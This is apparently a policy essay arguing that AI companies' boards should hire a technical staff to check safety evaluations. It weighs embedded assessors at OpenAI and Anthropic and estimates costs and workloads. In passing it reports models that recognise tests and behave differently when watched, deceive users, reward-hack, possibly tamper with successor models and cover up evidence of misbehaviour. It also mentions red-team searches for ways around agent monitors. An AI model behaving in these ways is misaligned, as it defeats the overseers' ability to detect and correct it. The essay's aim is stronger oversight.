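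METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this kind of work several times. METR received the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Such a review can find a serious weakness. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research, but METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

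A reader can't easily tell whether the numbers in a report are right. Suppose the model in the example actually deceived the user in 50 conversations, and the company's grading software caught only 10 of them. Board staff with access to the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, could read 600 chosen at random from those the software had passed. They would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one deception the software had missed, and the reading would take 50 hours at five minutes per transcript. The staff could also look for tests the company ran but left out of the report, or results from an earlier version of the model.

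The staff would also need to know how the company had set up each test. OpenAI explains that a model's performance depends partly on the "harness," the surrounding software that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task. A test with a poor harness could therefore miss a model's dangerous capabilities.

If the company never tested for a particular danger, the staff would have to run a new test. This is getting harder because models increasingly recognize tests and change their behavior. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehavior, warns in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that this affects tests for deception in particular. It reports in *Scheming research* that Meta's Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Testers therefore need to see more than a model's answers, such as its written reasoning and what happens inside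 it.

Some tests also need a lot of computing power. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, would become if someone retrained them to cause harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organizations outside the major developers could run such an experiment. So OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review its methods over several weeks. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. A board could require managers to respond to its staff's objections in the same way.

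The table gives rough estimates of what each kind of check would require for one model. The working days are the total for everyone involved, so two people working for a week count as ten days.

| | Reading the report | Re-examining raw results | Running new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unredacted report, internal criticism and the writers | Transcripts, grading software and records of omitted tests | The model, its written reasoning and earlier versions |
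| Computing power | Almost none | A little, to search transcripts | Modest for most tests, very large for retraining |
| Skill | Knowing how evaluations can mislead | Reading code and data as well | Designing tests that the model does not recognize |
| Working days | 10 | 40 | 30 for a narrow question, 500 for a broad one |

The estimates for new tests come from recent work by outsiders. According to METR's list of its projects, one of its employees spent three weeks looking for ways around the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later did the same at OpenAI. The first exercise took about 15 working days and the second about 30, and both found new vulnerabilities. The figure of 500 days is roughly what six people from Apollo would work during a four-month project at OpenAI.

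### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

No AI developer appears to have a board staff that checks its safety evaluations. The closest equivalent is the embedded assessors that OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting in autumn 2026. These assessors come from outside organizations but work inside the developer, with access to internal models and records.

Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst dangers. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and a model that works against its developer could already have tampered with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. For the same reasons, a board staff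 would need to start work while the company is still training the model.

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things they will examine:

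- whether training rewards such behavior
- whether tests can bring it out
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether the models' reasoning would give it away

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a shorter and narrower assignment. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking," in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they will see a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts. They will mostly re-examine raw results, but they can also run some of their own tests. Transluce is unpaid, but OpenAI will provide the computing power. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests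 for more access.

METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this arrangement to contract work and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

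Under its terms, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings directly to the SSC. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to remove other confidential material from its public report. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the SSC.

The SSC will therefore learn things about OpenAI's tests from people who do not work for OpenAI's managers. But its members will have to find time to read the findings and decide what to ask managers. By then, Transluce will have left, unless the larger assessment it plans with OpenAI for early 2027 goes ahead. A permanent staff could check later whether managers had fixed the problems. It could also look beyond the assignment OpenAI agreed with Transluce. BP's refinery expert had no mandate to look offshore, where the danger was.

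Transluce says the access OpenAI has given it is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think OpenAI's program falls far short of what Altman originally promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but he welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and he thinks the company chose good assessors.

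In early December, Apollo complained about its assignment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at another organization, Nightingale, said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. OpenAI said it was giving Apollo computing power, staff help, and access to models, training records and monitoring information.

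Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could give Apollo many kinds of records about a small part of its work. If so, Apollo might be able to show that one stage of training did not encourage a model to undermine its developer, but not that the finished model is safe. An outside assessor can complain publicly or leave. A board staff could ask the directors to order managers to provide the missing records, but it would have more power than an assessor only if the directors were willing to give that order.

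### Who would talk to the staff?

Records may not show that a researcher thought a test was too easy, or that her manager told her to stop working on a harder one. Apollo can talk to OpenAI's employees, but according to its account, quoted by Mowshowitz, it can't use information from these conversations in what it publishes unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

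The rule stops an assessor from publishing office rumors as fact. But it could also discourage employees from speaking, because asking OpenAI to confirm a claim may reveal who made it. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that her team dropped a test after the model failed it twice. If only four people knew about the test, her manager could probably guess who had talked.

A board staff that reported privately to directors would not need managers to confirm the researcher's story first. It could search the company's computers for the two failed tests and cite those records without mentioning the researcher. If it found nothing, it could tell the directors that an unnamed employee had made the claim, and managers could respond.

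The researcher would still be taking a risk, and the directors would have to protect her. They could forbid managers from asking who had spoken to the staff. The staff could also routinely interview 40 employees every three months, so that a meeting with any one of them would not look suspicious. The SSC or the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects could set up a confidential channel for safety concerns, like the one federal law requires audit committees to have for accounting.

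Former employees can speak more freely about the company's current managers, although what they know soon goes out of date. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers have called the terms of the embedded assessments unacceptable. A board staff could interview departing researchers while their knowledge is current and ask each which safety test they trusted least.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

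In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

Anthropic had already made an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and examine whether the models behave as intended. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

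Accenture has the money and staff to test many models, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may be reluctant to conclude that a leading model is unsafe to use. The record of pay consultants suggests that directors should look at all the business between Anthropic and Accenture, including any unrelated to evaluation.

METR has published more about its work at Anthropic than any other embedded assessor. Its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026, so most of this work came before the October announcement. The study took nearly 140 working days of staff time, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test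 scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic's only payment to METR was free use of its models, mainly for analyzing data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On METR's main measure, a score that combines many tests of ability, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

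The speed-up matters for safety because a company whose models improve twice as fast has half as much time to find the dangers in each new level of ability. It also led METR to disagree with part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR could read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

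METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A board staff could have found this disagreement. METR worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself, so a few skilled people with access to the company's figures had enough information to question its report. Anthropic's directors and trustees may have seen the private version too, but a busy trustee could easily miss the difference between "not yet by a factor of 2" and an estimate just below 2. A staff could have shown them the two statements side by side.

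METR published its review on November 5, almost four months after the date the report covered. Anthropic's trustees could have required an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A board staff that read drafts could have raised the problem before the executives approved the report.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

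Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it would not apply to a board staff. Directors have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so their staff could show them the evidence behind every conclusion. But outsiders would learn nothing from the staff's work unless the directors published some of it.

METR also worked on terms that Anthropic could have refused to renew. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies covered by an earlier project. In a comment on the report, a reader says METR acknowledges in a footnote that companies could leave the process without anyone knowing, and concludes that an evaluator in this position depends on good relations with the companies. A board staff would depend on the directors instead, so managers could not end its work by not inviting it back.

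### What a staff of eight could do

Suppose the SSC, or the directors elected by Anthropic's trust, hired six engineers at $1 million each to examine and test models, and two investigators at $400,000 each to interview employees and follow up complaints. Their salaries would total $6.8 million a year. Benefits, recruitment and a secure office might add 30%, or about $2 million.

Computing power would cost another $5 million a year if the company released ten important models and the staff spent $500,000 on each. A further $1 million would pay for outside specialists, such as biologists who could judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon. The total would be about $15 million a year.

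The figure for computing power is the least certain. If it were ten times as high, the staff would cost about $60 million a year. Anthropic's share of the Accenture investment would average at least $200 million a year, more than three times that cost. Even a nonprofit could afford a team of this size, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026.

Eight people each working 46 weeks a year would have 1,840 working days in total. By the table's estimates, they would need 80 days for each model: 10 to read the safety report, 40 to re-examine the results and 30 to run one narrow new test. Ten models would take 800 days. The staff could spend another 1,000 days on two broad investigations, each about as large as Apollo's, which would leave 40 days for everything else.

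The workload would be uneven through the year. All eight staff could check one model in two weeks, or 80 working days between them, if they did nothing else. But OpenAI launched three models in September 2026. Checking them all would have taken 240 working days, and the staff had only about 170 that month. They would have had to skip the new tests on some models or ask the SSC to delay a launch.

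A permanent staff could prepare for a busy month in ways a visiting assessor could not. It could check the grading software once, reuse that work for several models, and read test results as they came in during training. When managers wanted to release a model, the staff might need to examine only what had changed in the last few weeks.

### Internal audit and required audits

The company could get some of these benefits by expanding its internal audit department, as Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Internal auditors usually report to the board's audit committee, and Schuett thought they could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers.

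Schuett's proposal has the advantage that large companies already know how to give internal auditors access to records, and their managers are used to answering auditors' questions. Managers might find a rival staff more threatening. Schuett acknowledged that senior managers can capture an internal audit department, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognize bad practices.

In many companies, internal auditors mainly check whether employees followed the right procedure. At an AI developer, they might confirm that the safety team ran all the required tests, had a second person check the scores and got the right executive to approve the report. They could confirm all of this even if the grading software missed four out of five deceptions. To find that error, the audit department would need engineers who could read transcripts and test models. If outside directors also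 hired and dismissed the head of the department and set its budget, it would differ little from a board staff.

Outside assessors can compare companies, which employees of one company can't. METR has seen how both OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their AI agents, so it might notice that one of them lacks a safeguard the other considers essential. An assessor can also tell the public what it found, and its reputation does not depend on one company. But managers usually decide what it may examine, and it may leave just as it begins to understand the company. A board staff could track the assessors' recommendations and help the directors decide what the next assessor should examine.

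Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is the first US state to do this. A legal requirement is valuable because a company can't drop it after a bad result. However, a developer that releases ten models a year could release most of them between audits, and the auditor might not discover a faulty test for months.

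Developers that choose and pay their own auditors may prefer lenient ones. A company could reduce that risk by letting its outside directors choose the auditor with help from their staff. The staff could give the auditor their files for the year, and the auditor could check whether the staff had missed anything or grown too close to managers.

### How a staff could fail

Few engineers understand how safety evaluations go wrong, and AI developers, METR, Apollo, Accenture and governments all want to hire them. A board staff might get only people the others had turned down, or it might hire good people away from outside assessors and leave the public less well informed. Salaries of $1 million would help, but some researchers would rather build models or publish their work than write confidential memos. If the directors could hire only two excellent engineers, they should probably have them re-examine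 results rather than split their time among all three kinds of checks.

The staff would also depend on the company's tools. The developer would probably not let a copy of its newest model leave its own computers, so the staff would have to test it there. If the company's software failed to record some of what a model did, both the safety team and the board staff would miss it. In its summary of an October 2026 paper, METR warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and recommends protecting the software that records their actions as carefully as a company protects its security systems.

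The staff could write its own grading software and keep some of its tests secret from the people who train the models. It could also plant a few obvious violations in the company's systems to check whether the recording software detected them. These measures would catch some errors, but a staff of eight could not rebuild all of a developer's tools. It would be weaker than a laboratory that inspects a food manufacturer's plants, because the laboratory brings its own equipment and can take samples away.

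Time is a bigger problem if AI starts to do most of the research. A board staff that needs two weeks to check a model would be of little use if the company had a better model every two weeks. The staff could use AI to read transcripts faster, but if it used the company's own model to look for misbehavior, a flaw in that model could affect both the tests and the check. The staff would do better to use a competitor's model for at least some of the work, on computers inside the company so that no secrets got out.

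The worst outcome would be a staff whose approval made everyone less careful. Suppose the SSC, relying on managers' briefings, would question a release with a serious hidden flaw 30% of the time. If the committee instead relied completely on its staff, a staff that found half of such flaws would raise that rate to 50%, but one that found only a fifth would lower it to 20%, because the members would have stopped asking their own questions.

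Directors could lower this risk by requiring the staff to list what it had not checked. They should also accept that the staff will sometimes be unable to reach a conclusion. Apollo set a useful example in February 2026 when it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although it had examined a version of the model.

These objections are strongest against a staff that promises to find every danger by running new tests just before a release. They matter much less for re-examining the company's existing results, because METR did similar work with fewer than three full-time people. A staff could start by reviewing those results and add new tests once it had shown that it could find errors in the existing ones.

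### A trial with planted errors

OpenAI or Anthropic could test fairly cheaply whether a board staff would notice errors that a board committee misses. An outside organization would take copies of the safety reports and test records for ten past models and plant four errors in each set. It might delete a failed test, use scores from an older version of a model, change the grading software so that it missed some deceptions, or average one bad result with several good ones. The errors would be only in the copies, so they wouldn't affect real decisions.

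One group of directors would receive the reports and a briefing from managers who did not know where the errors were. A second group would receive the same material plus the findings of an eight-person staff that had spent two weeks on each model. Neither group could include anyone who remembered the original results well enough to spot the changes. If the first group found 4 of the 40 errors and the second found 16, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

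A team of outside assessors could check the same records under terms like Transluce's, with managers deciding whether to grant its requests for more access. If the team found as many errors as the board staff did, the company could rely on outside assessors and have them report to the board. If it found far fewer, its access requests would help show whether the team lacked access or skill.

The trial should also have the directors decide, after the staff's review, whether to release each model, delay it or ask for more tests. Independent experts could then judge whether those decisions were reasonable. A staff that found 16 errors but changed none of the directors' decisions would not be worth $15 million a year.

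Planted errors can't show whether a staff would discover a danger that nobody has thought of. To test this, the company could let the staff work alongside its safety team on the next few models and ask each group to list its concerns before seeing the other's list. After the models had been in use for six months, the company would know which concerns had been justified and who had raised them first.
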